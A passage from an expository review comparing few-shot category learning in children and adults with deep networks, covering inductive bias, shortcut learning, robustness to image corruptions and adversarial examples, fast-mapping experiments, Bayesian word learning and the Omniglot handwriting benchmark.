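# Learning object categories from few examples: how people differ from deep networks, and what the difference means for robustness

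## The argument from inductive bias, and the terms it uses

Object recognition is the ability to tell by sight what kind of thing something is, such as a dog or a chair. Children acquire it in their first years. Deep neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Since about 2012, they have been able to recognise objects almost as well as people, at least in clear photographs. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers compare children with networks because they seem to learn this ability in very different ways.

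Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, illustrate how children learn categories with a two-year-old who sees a tractor for the first time, a green John Deere working in a field, and hears its name. From then on the child recognises red Massey-Fergusons, antique tractors and ride-on mowers as tractors, but not backhoes or trucks. The story is only an illustration, but psychologists have repeatedly found the same ability in laboratory experiments. It is an example of few-shot learning, which means learning a new category from a handful of labelled examples (here just one), usually after much earlier learning.

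Networks are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, or about 1,300 per category. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, note that these networks and human adults both score close to the maximum in laboratory tests with undistorted photographs. When the photographs are noisy or smeared, adults cope but these networks do badly.

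According to a common argument, both differences arise because people have good expectations about what will matter in a new object and networks don't. Without those expectations, the argument goes, networks need a lot of data and their performance is easily disrupted. Several terms in this argument have technical meanings that readers need to know to judge it.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers test it

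A network receives a photograph as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 150,528 numbers. The network passes these through layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each category. The arithmetic depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers that start out random.

To train the network, a program feeds in a labelled photograph $x$ and computes a penalty from the probability $p(c^* \mid x)$ that the network gives to the correct category $c^*$. The most common penalty is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p(c^* \mid x)$, which is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the penalty, then changes each weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with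 more photographs, going through the whole collection many times. Nothing in this process specifies that the word "tractor" refers to the machine and not to the field.

Before training a network, researchers set aside a random sample of the labelled pictures as a test set, and after training they count the network's errors on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) report in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that, when choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the early network AlexNet gets 43.5% of the held-out pictures wrong and the later ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong. Such a test exposes a network that has only memorised its training pictures. But a random split gives the test pictures the same peculiarities as the training pictures, so a network that relies on one of those peculiarities will pass.

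### Why no learner can do without a bias

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows the difficulty with a toy problem that can be reproduced with five pictures. Three show a white star on black and two show a white moon. The stars happen to be larger than the moons and to sit at the top right or bottom left, while the moons sit at the top left or bottom right. A learner can label all five correctly by sorting by shape, counting white dots or looking only at position. A sixth picture shows a small star at the top left. Sorting by shape labels it a star, but the other two rules label it a moon, and nothing in the five labelled pictures favours either answer.

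This problem is general, and it arises even for pictures of only three dots, each black or white. There are $2^3 = 8$ such pictures, and $2^8 = 256$ ways of labelling each of them "star" or "moon". Once a teacher has labelled five, three pictures remain, and $2^3 = 8$ complete labellings agree with the teacher's labels. For any one of the remaining pictures, four of those labellings make it a star and four make it a moon, so a learner that treats all eight as equally likely can only guess. With $n$ dots there are $2^n$ pictures and $2^{2^n}$ labellings, so the problem is much worse for photographs. According to *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021), people escape it because most possible images look like noise to them, and they only learn to label a tiny and highly structured fraction of the rest.

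A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. A learner without one could not generalise at all. Geirhos and colleagues trace a network's bias to its architecture, its training data, its loss function and the procedure for adjusting its weights. Their three-layer network, trained to tell stars from moons, learned to classify them by position, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category. A convolutional network would not have relied on position in this way, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

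The "no free lunch" theorems generalise the three-dot calculation. They show that, averaged over all possible labellings, every learner does equally well on pictures it has not seen. People often cite these theorems as proof that each kind of problem needs its own tailored bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) disagree in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Almost all the labellings in that average are patternless, whereas real problems mostly produce data that a short computer program could reproduce, and they argue that neural networks share this bias towards simplicity. They also show that architectures built for vision can compress data from unrelated fields. The theorems therefore establish that children and networks both have inductive biases, but only experiments can support the claim that children's are better.

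### Distorted images and adversarial images

The star-and-moon network failed when the pictures changed. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the kinds of images a system was trained on and the kinds it is tested on. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails after such a shift. Geirhos and colleagues collect cases from practice. Networks that have mostly seen cows on grass misclassify a cow on a beach. Another network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and could make a fairly good guess from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

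Blur, noise and fog are distribution shifts too. To measure their effect, Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's held-out photographs. They define a classifier's corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big],$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $x$ a picture from the ordinary distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ its correct label and $c$ a corruption from the set $C$. In words, it is the chance of a correct answer, averaged over corruptions in proportion to how often they occur in the world. *Distortion robustness* will be the general name here for how well recognition holds up when images are degraded without intent to fool.

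An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, by a change computed to make a particular model err. In the case that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) retells, a picture of a panda with an alteration invisible to people comes out of the network as a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal statement. For a picture $x$ whose correct category is $c^*$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$, a list of numbers to add to the picture, such that

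$$\arg\max_{c'} p(c' \mid x+\delta) \neq c^* \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

The left-hand condition requires that the category with the highest probability be a wrong one. The right-hand condition keeps the change small. In the most common version, the size of $\delta$ is the largest change to any single number in the picture, and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, so no value may change by more than 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who knows the weights can find $\delta$ with much the same calculus that trains the network, by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to increase the penalty.

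*Robust accuracy* is, in principle, the share of test pictures for which the network answers correctly and no such $\delta$ exists. Nobody can try every possible $\delta$, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the pictures that the network still classifies correctly under all of them. The measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. One standard network in the study by Salvatore and colleagues, tested on small photographs in ten categories, classifies 94.78% of clean pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%.

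Distortion robustness is a network's average accuracy over image changes chosen without regard to the network. Robust accuracy measures whether the network is still right under the worst change anyone can find for it. Suppose that exactly one of a thousand small changes to a picture makes the network err. Its average accuracy over those changes is 99.9%, but the picture counts as an error in robust accuracy if an attacker can find that one change.

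Experiments confirm that distortion robustness and robust accuracy can diverge, though results differ on how far. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) conclude in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two are independent. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples generated against it during training, could strongly reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially under fog and changes of contrast. Two earlier studies had found the opposite, but one of them used a defence that later proved not to stop attacks. The direction of the effect probably depends on the dataset and the method. In either case, a gain in distortion robustness is poor evidence of a gain in robust accuracy, and an argument about "robustness"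 needs evidence for both.

### The argument in five steps

The roboticist's version of the argument is short. George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, a commentary on an article by Brenden Lake and colleagues about machines that learn like people, holds that evolution found a set of inductive biases suited to learning in this world, and that the brain's efficiency and robustness both come from them. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

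1. People need far fewer examples than networks to learn a new category.
2. Inductive bias makes the difference, and not some experience that the comparison leaves out.
3. The networks' biases lead them to cues that people do not use.
4. Reliance on those cues causes the networks' brittleness.
5. So networks with human biases would be robust.

Most authors defend only part of this argument. *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* attributes artificial networks' tendency to learn patterns that hold only in the training data to their rather nonspecific biases. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, go further and test the conclusion. They emphasize "how a model learns, not merely how much it learns". They identify the networks' reliance on surface texture and their weakness under distortion and attack as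 problems, and propose to fix them all by training networks on images that sharpen as an infant's eyesight does.

Comparing how many examples a child and a network need is complicated by what each has already learned. A two-year-old who learns what a tractor is from one example has already had two years of visual experience. Smith and Slone argue that the child's tendency to extend a name by shape is itself learned, through the slow acquisition of about 50 to 150 object categories. A *pretrained network* has also learned from a large dataset before it is trained on the new category, so it is a fairer match for the two-year-old than a network that starts from random weights.

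This complicates the contrast between bias and experience. The child's tendency to generalise "tractor" by shape is an inductive bias, since it selects one generalisation from the many that fit a single example, but it may also be a product of experience. George means biases that evolution supplied, whereas Geirhos and colleagues count the training data among the things that determine a bias. The second step is therefore informative only if it is about where the child's preferences came from, and specifically whether a learner with the same experience but a different starting point would have acquired them too.

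The argument also requires that the bias cause the brittleness. A network might depend on texture and be brittle without one causing the other, and Geirhos and colleagues claim only that adversarial examples are "at least partly" a consequence of shortcut learning. Even a causal link wouldn't be enough to establish the conclusion, because correcting a bad bias may help against fog but do little against an attacker.

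Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measured data efficiency and robustness in the same systems. They scored 491 vision models by how well each model's similarities between pairs of pictures agreed with more than 425,000 human judgements. The more human-like models did better on sketches and other renditions of familiar objects, even after a correction for ordinary accuracy. For few-shot learning the relation was U-shaped, with models at both high and low agreement beating those in the middle. The paper's theory predicts this. A pupil who knows that most of a teacher's answers are reversed can reverse them back, but answers that are right half the time carry no information. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that likeness to people is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. Their result supports part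 of the argument, but it is a correlation among existing models. Also, the "natural adversarial examples" on which human-like models did better are unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong, not computed attacks.

Researchers who reject or amend the argument usually take one of three positions. George, like Lake and colleagues, stresses structured prior knowledge. On this view, a learner needs assumptions about how the world is organized that are specific enough to make learning quick and general enough to keep it versatile. Smith and Slone emphasize the child's particular experience, in which a very few objects recur often, change slowly and smoothly in view, and appear in an order that depends on the child's growing ability to sit, reach and walk. The third position relies on large amounts of data. Its boldest statement is the paper *Direct Fit to Nature*, which TechTalks' *Artificial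 neural networks are more similar to the brain* (2020) quotes as describing neural computation as "brute-force direct fitting". As Huber and colleagues acknowledge, networks trained on collections far larger than ImageNet have reached human-level robustness to distorted images, which is strong evidence for this position.

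## What children and adults learn from a few examples

The argument's first step is that people need far fewer examples than networks to learn a new category, but "learning a category" covers tasks of very different difficulty. A three-year-old who has seen hundreds of dogs and hears a French visitor call one *chien* only has to attach a name to a category she already has. An adult who sees a pangolin for the first time has to add a category, but he can build on many others, for example by thinking of the animal as an anteater with scales. An infant who cannot yet tell cups from bowls has to form one of her first categories with almost nothing to build on.

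In experiments, children and adults can learn a name from one to three examples, though children may grasp only part of its meaning and then forget it. Adults can also add a new category to those they already have after a single example. The experiments don't show that infants form their first categories quickly, and some evidence suggests that learning is slow at the start.

According to Snedeker, Brent and Gleitman (2001), an ordinary child acquires about 10,000 words in the first five years, or about five or six a day. We can't tell from this rate how many times a child has to hear each word, because a child who was always learning a thousand words at once, each over half a year, would learn words at the same rate. To find out, researchers have to teach a word that no child knows and control how often each child hears it.

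### Fast mapping

In *Acquiring a Single New Word*, Carey and Bartlett (1978) taught nursery-school children that "chromium" meant olive green. To imitate the way children pick up words in passing, they had the children's own teachers use the word during ordinary activities. While setting up for snacks, for example, a teacher might point out two trays to a child and ask for the chromium one, "not the red one". The child could fetch the right tray just by avoiding the red one, and nobody told the child there was a word to learn.

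Nineteen children aged 3 years to 3 years 10 months heard the word once in this way. Seven to ten days later, a researcher showed each child nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 picked olive, but so did 6 of 20 other children who had never heard the word. Those children may have picked it because it looked odd among the other colours. The difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance.

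Two other tests gave slightly better evidence. In one, the researcher asked which of several words were colours. Eight children did well enough on familiar words to show that they understood the question, and four of them accepted "chromium" as a colour and rejected the made-up word "tearval". In the other, the researcher asked the children to name the colour olive, and one called it "crum".

Carey and Bartlett called this first, partial grasp of a word *fast mapping*, and distinguished it from the slow process of working out the rest of the meaning. To follow this slower learning, they had the teachers use the word twice more, ten weeks after the first time. By the end, one child had learned the full meaning and eight gave no clear sign of having learned anything. Most of the others had learned part of it. Some knew that chromium was a colour, and some seemed to know that olive had its own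 name but said "I forgot" when they tried to produce it. Two children had concluded that "chromium" was another word for green. One of them was the child who had said "crum" and passed every test after hearing the word once, so a child can fast-map a word correctly and still lose the meaning within three months.

Swingley observes that psychologists came to treat children's accuracy in fast mapping as what needed explaining, although fewer than one in ten of the children in the study appeared to have linked the word to its intended meaning.

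Olive may have been unusually hard to learn. Before the experiment, 78% of the children made mistakes when they sorted coloured strips into matching boxes, most often by confusing olive with green, brown or grey. Many of them therefore had to learn to tell olive apart from similar colours as well as learn its name. The method also works for shapes and textures. In *Word learning in children* (1987), Heibeck and Markman contrasted new words with familiar ones for two-, three- and four-year-olds, and found that the children could use the contrast to work out what the new words meant.

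### Why three examples narrow a meaning

Suppose a child hears someone call a Dalmatian a "fep". The word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal, or something odder like "spotted thing" or "front half of a dog". Many psychologists think children expect a new noun to name a whole object and a natural kind of thing, which rules out the odder meanings but leaves the other three. If the child then hears the same word for three different Dalmatians, "dog" and "animal" still fit, but most people would guess that "fep" means Dalmatian.

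Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, explain the guess as a response to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant dog, a speaker who chose dogs at random would be unlikely to choose three Dalmatians in a row. They make this precise with Bayes' rule:

$$p(h \mid X) \propto p(X \mid h)\,p(h).$$

Here $h$ is a possible meaning and $X$ is the set of examples. The prior, $p(h)$, is how plausible the learner finds the meaning before seeing any examples. The likelihood, $p(X \mid h)$, is the chance of getting these particular examples if the meaning is right. If the speaker picks each of $n$ examples at random from everything the word covers, then

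$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{\text{size}(h)}\right)^{n}$$

as long as the meaning covers all the examples, and zero otherwise. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the *size principle*. It favours smaller categories over larger ones that also fit, and each further example strengthens the preference.

To see how fast the preference grows, suppose "dog" covers 100 objects and "Dalmatian" covers 5 of them. The chance of picking any particular Dalmatian is 1/5 if the word means Dalmatian and 1/100 if it means dog, so one example favours the narrow meaning by 20 to 1. Three examples favour it by $20^3$, or 8,000, to 1.

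The prior can also favor the broader meaning. Suppose the child starts by thinking that a new noun is 40 times as likely to mean dog as Dalmatian, and considers no other meanings. Each example multiplies the odds in favor of Dalmatian by 20. After one example, the odds still favor dog by 40 to 20, so the child should think it two-thirds likely that a poodle is a fep. After three examples, the odds favor Dalmatian by 8,000 to 40, and the probability that a poodle is a fep falls to about 0.5%.

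The calculation depends on the speaker choosing examples at random. Three Dalmatians provide much less information if they are the only dogs the speaker owns.

Xu and Tenenbaum argue that two older accounts of word learning can't explain the change between one example and three. The first says that children eliminate meanings that don't fit the examples, but the second and third Dalmatians fit every meaning that the first one did. The second says that children track how often a word occurs together with various features. "Fep" has occurred with the features of both dogs and Dalmatians every time, so these frequencies give no reason to prefer one meaning over the other.

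They tested their prediction on 22 adults, who saw photographs, and on two groups of 36 children aged between three and a half and five, who saw toys. The learners saw one or three objects with a new name, and then had to help a puppet that spoke another language by finding the others that the name applied to.

The first group of children picked freely from 24 toys, and their choices followed the predicted pattern only roughly, perhaps because some were reluctant to pick more than a few. With the second group, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked about each. When there was only one example, she named it three times so that every child heard the new word equally often. The table gives the results for the adults and this second group. It uses dogs as an illustration, but the figures are averages over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

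| Examples the learner saw | Adults: extended to other dogs | Adults: extended to other animals | Children: extended to other dogs | Children: extended to other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three dogs of different breeds | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Three examples changed the children's choices in the same directions as the adults'. Children who saw three dogs of one breed applied the word more narrowly than those who saw a single dog, even though both groups heard it three times. They must have taken account of how many different objects had the name.

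After a single example, the children accepted only 40% of the other dogs, while the adults accepted 76%, but the children accepted more of the other animals than the adults did. One example isn't enough to determine what a word means, so neither response is strictly a mistake. But the nouns that children hear most, such as "dog", name categories of medium breadth. A child who generalises like this will use some of those nouns too narrowly (under-extension) and others too broadly (over-extension). Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults prefer categories of medium breadth because of their long experience with words. If so, adults' skill at learning from one example comes partly from the many examples they have already seen.

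The experiment mainly tests how children attach names to categories, because it used kinds of object familiar to children of this age, such as dogs and trucks. Xu and Tenenbaum doubt that the children were just translating words they knew, since an earlier study found that only about half of four-year-olds knew the word "animal", and English has no single word for a yellow truck. But children can have a category without having a word for it, so they may still have known these categories before the experiment.

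The model also starts with categories. Xu and Tenenbaum built its list of possible meanings by asking adults how similar the objects were and grouping the objects into a tree. If the model instead treated every possible set of objects as an equally plausible meaning, the size principle would always select the set containing only the examples, and the model would never generalise to a new object. The previous section's calculation with three-dot pictures also showed that a learner without a bias can't generalise. The size principle explains how people choose among the categories they consider, but not where those categories come from.

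The children also answered right after seeing the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum note that examples in everyday life may come far apart, and that children may forget the earlier ones before they see the next. This may be one reason children learn words for narrow and broad categories later than words like "dog".

### Adding a category of unfamiliar objects

To study how people learn a new category, researchers need objects that nobody has seen. Such experiments with children led to the idea of a naming shape bias, the tendency to extend a new object name to things of the same shape. Adults' generalisations from one example are harder to describe with a single rule.

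Morgenstern, Schmidt and Fleming (2019), in *One-shot categorization of novel object classes in humans*, recruited 500 people online and showed them 20 families of invented shapes. They describe the procedure in *A dataset for evaluating one-shot categorization of novel object classes* (2020). For each family, they designed a base shape with several limbs, and a program made variants by changing the limbs' position, length, width and orientation. Each participant saw a test shape with either 1 or 16 members of a family around it, and judged whether it belonged with them. Except in a final attention check, nobody judged the same family twice, so that the shapes were new each time.

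How people generalised depended systematically on how many samples they saw and how much the samples varied. Morgenstern and colleagues compared people's judgments with those of two computer models, one that measured more than 100 properties of each shape and AlexNet, an early ImageNet network. When people had seen 16 samples, both models matched their judgments without any adjustment. When people had seen only one, the models matched their judgments only if the researchers weighted the features differently for each object.

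Morgenstern and colleagues infer from this that people who see a single example work out what is distinctive about that object, whereas a fixed set of features is enough once there are many examples. The inference rests on the failure of two models, and a third with better features might not have needed the adjustment. Even so, the result shows that the gap between people and an ordinary network of the time appeared with one example and had closed by 16.

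A yes-or-no judgment about similar shapes might reflect only how similar they look. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task*, Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by asking people to invent members of a category. Seventeen adults each saw eight unfamiliar shapes, one at a time, and for each shape drew 12 new objects of the same kind, producing 1,632 drawings in total.

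The drawings were more than poor copies. Tiedemann and colleagues paired some of them with careful copies by other people, and a new group of viewers picked out the copy in 95% of the pairs. Another 15 people sorted 320 of the drawings into the eight categories and were right 86% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They were right 79% of the time even for the drawings that looked least like the original.

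The people who made the drawings usually kept an object's parts and changed their size or orientation. When another group marked the matching parts, they matched 71% of the original shape's area to the drawing, compared with 18% when the drawing belonged to a different category. Swapping the distinctive parts of two objects also made them appear to swap categories.

This is the strongest evidence here that one example can be enough to learn a new category, since the people who made the drawings had to decide for themselves what could vary. But the sorting task was easier than it may sound, because some of the eight shapes had straight edges and others had curved ones. The drawings preserved this difference almost perfectly, so a viewer could rule out several categories at a glance.

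People can also recognise a particular new object after very little practice. In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, adults learned to distinguish two new objects in ten practice trials, using one picture of each. They then had to recognise the objects after changes in position, size, rotation and background. An earlier experiment in the same study suggested that people learn faster than the tested computer models from their first few views of an object.

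All these participants had decades of visual experience and had seen plants branch and animals grow limbs. *Human shape perception spontaneously discovers the biological origin* (2025) raises the possibility that people classify a new shape partly by inferring what process produced it. Infants have had little chance to learn about such processes.

### First words and first categories

Infants can't follow instructions, so researchers study what they understand by measuring where they look. Bergelson and Swingley (2012), in *At 6–9 months, human infants know the meanings of many common nouns*, showed infants sets of pictures while a parent named one picture in each set. From the infants' gaze, they concluded that infants know several common words from about six months. Psychologists had thought that infants begin to understand words between 9 and 15 months. Bergelson and Swingley (2015), in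 *Early word comprehension in infants*, repeated the experiment with new words and pairs of videos. The 49 infants, aged 6 to 16 months, looked at the named video more often than chance would predict, and they did much better from around 14 months.

Some of this knowledge seems to extend to whole categories. According to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues, 2025), several experiments have found that infants of 6 to 12 months look at the named thing even when the picture shows an instance they have never seen. An infant who had learned "cup" only as the name of her own cup wouldn't do this.

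Other laboratories have had trouble finding the effect. Steil, Friedrich and Schild (2021), in *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds*, tested 42 infants with the voice of an unfamiliar man. Overall, the infants looked at the named picture no more than at the other one, but they did better when one of the two words was more common. *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* likewise reports success only when the words differed in frequency. Infants' word knowledge at this age is probably real but easily disrupted, and some of what looks like understanding may be sensitivity to how common a word or an object is.

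These experiments test infants on words they have picked up at home over months, and nobody counted how many examples they had seen. So even if every one of the experiments had succeeded, they wouldn't show that infants learn categories from few examples.

Ramirez and colleagues describe a diary study by the psychologist Carolyn Mervis, in which three objects dominated her one-year-old son's experience of the word "duck": a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. A child sees his own things many times and from many angles, so even three objects may give him many images.

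Better evidence for quick learning comes from still younger infants. *Meaning as mentalization* describes studies in which three-month-olds saw a set of objects paired consistently with either a made-up word or a tone. With the word, they formed a category and extended it to new members. Looking times can be interpreted in more than one way, however. In *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model*, infants grew used to a single new object and then treated others with the same underlying skeleton as similar to it. According to the paper, such experiments can't easily distinguish learning a category from noticing a resemblance. The comparison with tones partly addresses this problem for the three-month-olds, because the objects resembled each other just as much without the word. But those infants had a set of examples to learn from, and forming a group during an experiment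 requires much less than knowing what a cup is.

Children's first spoken or understood words also come slowly. *Fast mapping of multiple words* (Wilkinson, Ross and Diamond, 2003) gives an average of about three new words a week at first, whereas older toddlers and preschoolers seem to learn many every day. One likely reason is that knowing some words helps children learn others. In *Semantic priming supports infants’ ability to learn names of unseen objects* (Luchkina and Waxman, 2025), infants of 12 and 15 months saw related things, such as fruits, and heard their names, then heard a name for a hidden object. Luchkina and Waxman conclude that this preparation can help infants learn the new name. Samuelson and McMurray (2017) argue more generally that children learn words by applying simple processes, which aren't specific to language, to richly structured input.

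The slow start can recur when a child begins learning a new kind of word. Carey and Bartlett describe a 1978 dissertation in which Rice taught colour words to 11 children of about three who knew none. The children needed an average of 85 trials to learn to call red objects "red", and 52 to learn "green". Telling the two colours apart took longer. Four children had not managed it after 1,000 trials over several weeks, and the rest needed an average of 430.

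In the chromium experiment, by contrast, children who knew only one or two colour words learned as much as children who knew nine or more. Rice's children may have been slow to learn words in general, which would exaggerate the contrast. But Carey and Bartlett conclude that a child has to know at least one colour word before she can fast-map another. If they are right, a child needs many examples to learn a name even for something she can already see, until she has learned that words can refer to that kind of thing.

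## One-shot and few-shot learning in machines

Networks start slowly, as Rice's three-year-olds did with their first colour words. But once a network has trained on ImageNet, it can often tell two unfamiliar animals apart after a single photograph of each. People who contrast a child's few examples with a network's millions are usually comparing a late stage of the child's learning with all of the network's.

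The best-known test that gives people and machines the same new category, after some earlier experience, uses handwriting.

### Omniglot and Bayesian program learning

*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) introduced Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. It includes the finished picture of each character and the pen movements that produced it. Characters from foreign alphabets are new to most people but simple enough for a program to capture much of the structure people see in them.

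In the main test, a participant sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and has to find the same character among 20 from that alphabet drawn by someone else. Forty people had an average error rate of 4.5%, compared with 95% for guessing. They answered quickly and were not rewarded for accuracy, so more careful people might do better, as Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum note in their progress report *The Omniglot challenge* (2019).

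Lake and colleagues prepared several computer models for the test with 964 characters from 30 other alphabets. Their own model, Bayesian program learning, treats a character as a short program for drawing it. It invents a new character in four steps:

1. It picks the number of strokes, and the number of pen movements in each, according to how often each number occurs in the 30 alphabets.
2. It builds each stroke from a library of short movements, in which each movement affects which one is likely to come next.
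3. It sets the size and curve of each movement.
4. It decides roughly where each stroke begins, which may be at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along one, or in a place of its own.

These choices make up a recipe, $\psi$. To produce a copy of the character, the model follows the recipe with small random changes to the strokes, shifts or stretches the whole character, and inks it onto a grid of pixels. If the $m$-th copy has movements $\theta^{(m)}$ and image $I^{(m)}$, the probability of a recipe together with $M$ copies is

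$$P(\psi)\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(I^{(m)}\mid\theta^{(m)})\,P(\theta^{(m)}\mid\psi).$$

The term $P(\psi)$ is a prior, as in Xu and Tenenbaum's account of word learning. It assigns higher probability to characters built from common movements than to those built from unusual ones.

To recognise a character, the model searches for recipes that could have produced the one example and keeps the few that explain it best. Then it adjusts these recipes to fit each of the 20 test images and computes $\log P(I^{(2)}\mid I^{(1)})$, the log probability of the test image given the example. It chooses the image with the highest score. Two copies of a letter that share few inked pixels will still score well if the same strokes in the same arrangement could have produced both.

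Lake and colleagues' model got 3.3% wrong, about the same as people. A convolutional network that had learned to classify the 964 background characters got 13.5% wrong, and another network designed for one-shot comparison got 8.0% wrong. The error rate of Lake and colleagues' model rose to 14.0% when they allowed it only one stroke per character, and to 11.0% when they disrupted what it had learned about how copies of a character vary.

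The model could also draw new copies of a character. Judges who tried to tell these from copies drawn by people were right 52% of the time, and only 3 of 48 did reliably better than guessing.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better prior, because the model also had better data. It was trained on recorded pen movements, while the networks were trained only on pictures, and its designers had built in the assumption that characters consist of strokes. The people also had the advantage of years of reading and writing. *The Omniglot Jr. challenge* raises the question of whether a similar model would describe children who lack this experience, and introduces a set of Omniglot characters drawn by children aged three to six.

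Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so Lake and colleagues retrained the models on only five to bring their experience closer to people's. Lake and colleagues' model still got about 4% wrong, but the convolutional network's error rate rose to about 23%.

### Progress on Omniglot since 2015

Many researchers adopted Omniglot, but most made the test easier. They asked networks to distinguish characters from different alphabets, which look less alike than characters from the same alphabet. They also trained on more alphabets and quadrupled the number of training characters by rotating each one by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and counting each rotation as a new character.

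For the 2019 report, Lake and colleagues ran one of the best new methods, the prototypical network, on the original test. The table gives error rates from the report. The first three columns of figures are for the harder task, in which all 20 characters come from one alphabet.

| Learner | 30 training alphabets | 5 training alphabets | 30 alphabets plus rotated characters | Easier task, different alphabets |
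|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | | | |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.2% | | |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Variational homoencoder | 18.7% | | | 4.8% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | | | |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The prototypical network seemed to match people on the easier task, but it did no better than the simple network of 2015 on the original, harder one. The attentive recurrent comparator, which repeatedly switches between two images to compare them, made fewer errors than people on the harder task, but only when its training included the rotated characters and randomly stretched and shifted copies of the training images.

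This explains why later papers disagree about whether Omniglot is solved. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) introduced a replacement because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reports that Omniglot's creators considered the challenge still open, because networks had not reached human accuracy on the original task without heavy use of altered training images. Both claims are right, but they refer to different versions of the test. A network can match people at one-shot recognition of characters, but in these tests it needed many more background characters than a person is likely to have learned.

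### Whether to build the knowledge in

In *Building machines that learn and think like people*, the article to which George was responding, Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2017) conjectured more generally that learning as quickly and flexibly as people do requires compositional and causal knowledge. Compositional knowledge lets a learner describe a new thing as a new arrangement of familiar parts, so someone who knows about wheels and handlebars has much less to learn about an unfamiliar two-wheeled vehicle. Causal knowledge is knowledge of how a thing came to look as it does. It helps a reader see that two untidy copies of a letter came from the same hand movements.

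The case rests partly on how quickly people learn. They pick up a new Atari game in minutes, while programs typically had 900 hours of play on each game. On Omniglot, the best evidence comes from the results with five alphabets. With this smaller background training set, Bayesian program learning performed almost as well as before, while the networks did much worse. The recursive cortical network, whose design is more explicitly compositional than that of the other networks, also outperformed them without extra characters.

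In 2019 Lake and colleagues called these built-in assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from little background experience, and cited three critical replies. Botvinick and others want machines to acquire their own models of the world with as little hand engineering as possible (*Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*). Hansen and others argue that a network can draw on knowledge it has learned (*Building on prior knowledge without building it in*). Davis and Marcus object that people know much more about things than how they were produced (*Causal generative models are just a start*).

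Handwriting is an unusually favourable case for built-in causal knowledge because everyone knows how a pen makes a letter, while nobody can write a comparable program for what makes a dog look the way it does. In 2015, Lake and colleagues suggested extending their approach to tools, vehicles and furniture, but expected this to need more complex programs. They also acknowledged that a model might learn the causal knowledge they had built in, given suitable experience with many categories. If so, they and their critics disagree about how much of that knowledge must be built in from the start. The Omniglot results show only that building it in works well for characters.

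### Learning a new category by averaging

Most of the knowledge needed to recognize new categories in photographs can come from earlier training. A network trained on ImageNet turns each picture into a list of *features*, the numbers that its last layer uses to choose among the 1,000 categories. ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers in a picture to 2,048 features. A programmer can leave the network unchanged, average the features of a few pictures from each new category, and assign any further picture to the category whose average is closest to that picture's features.

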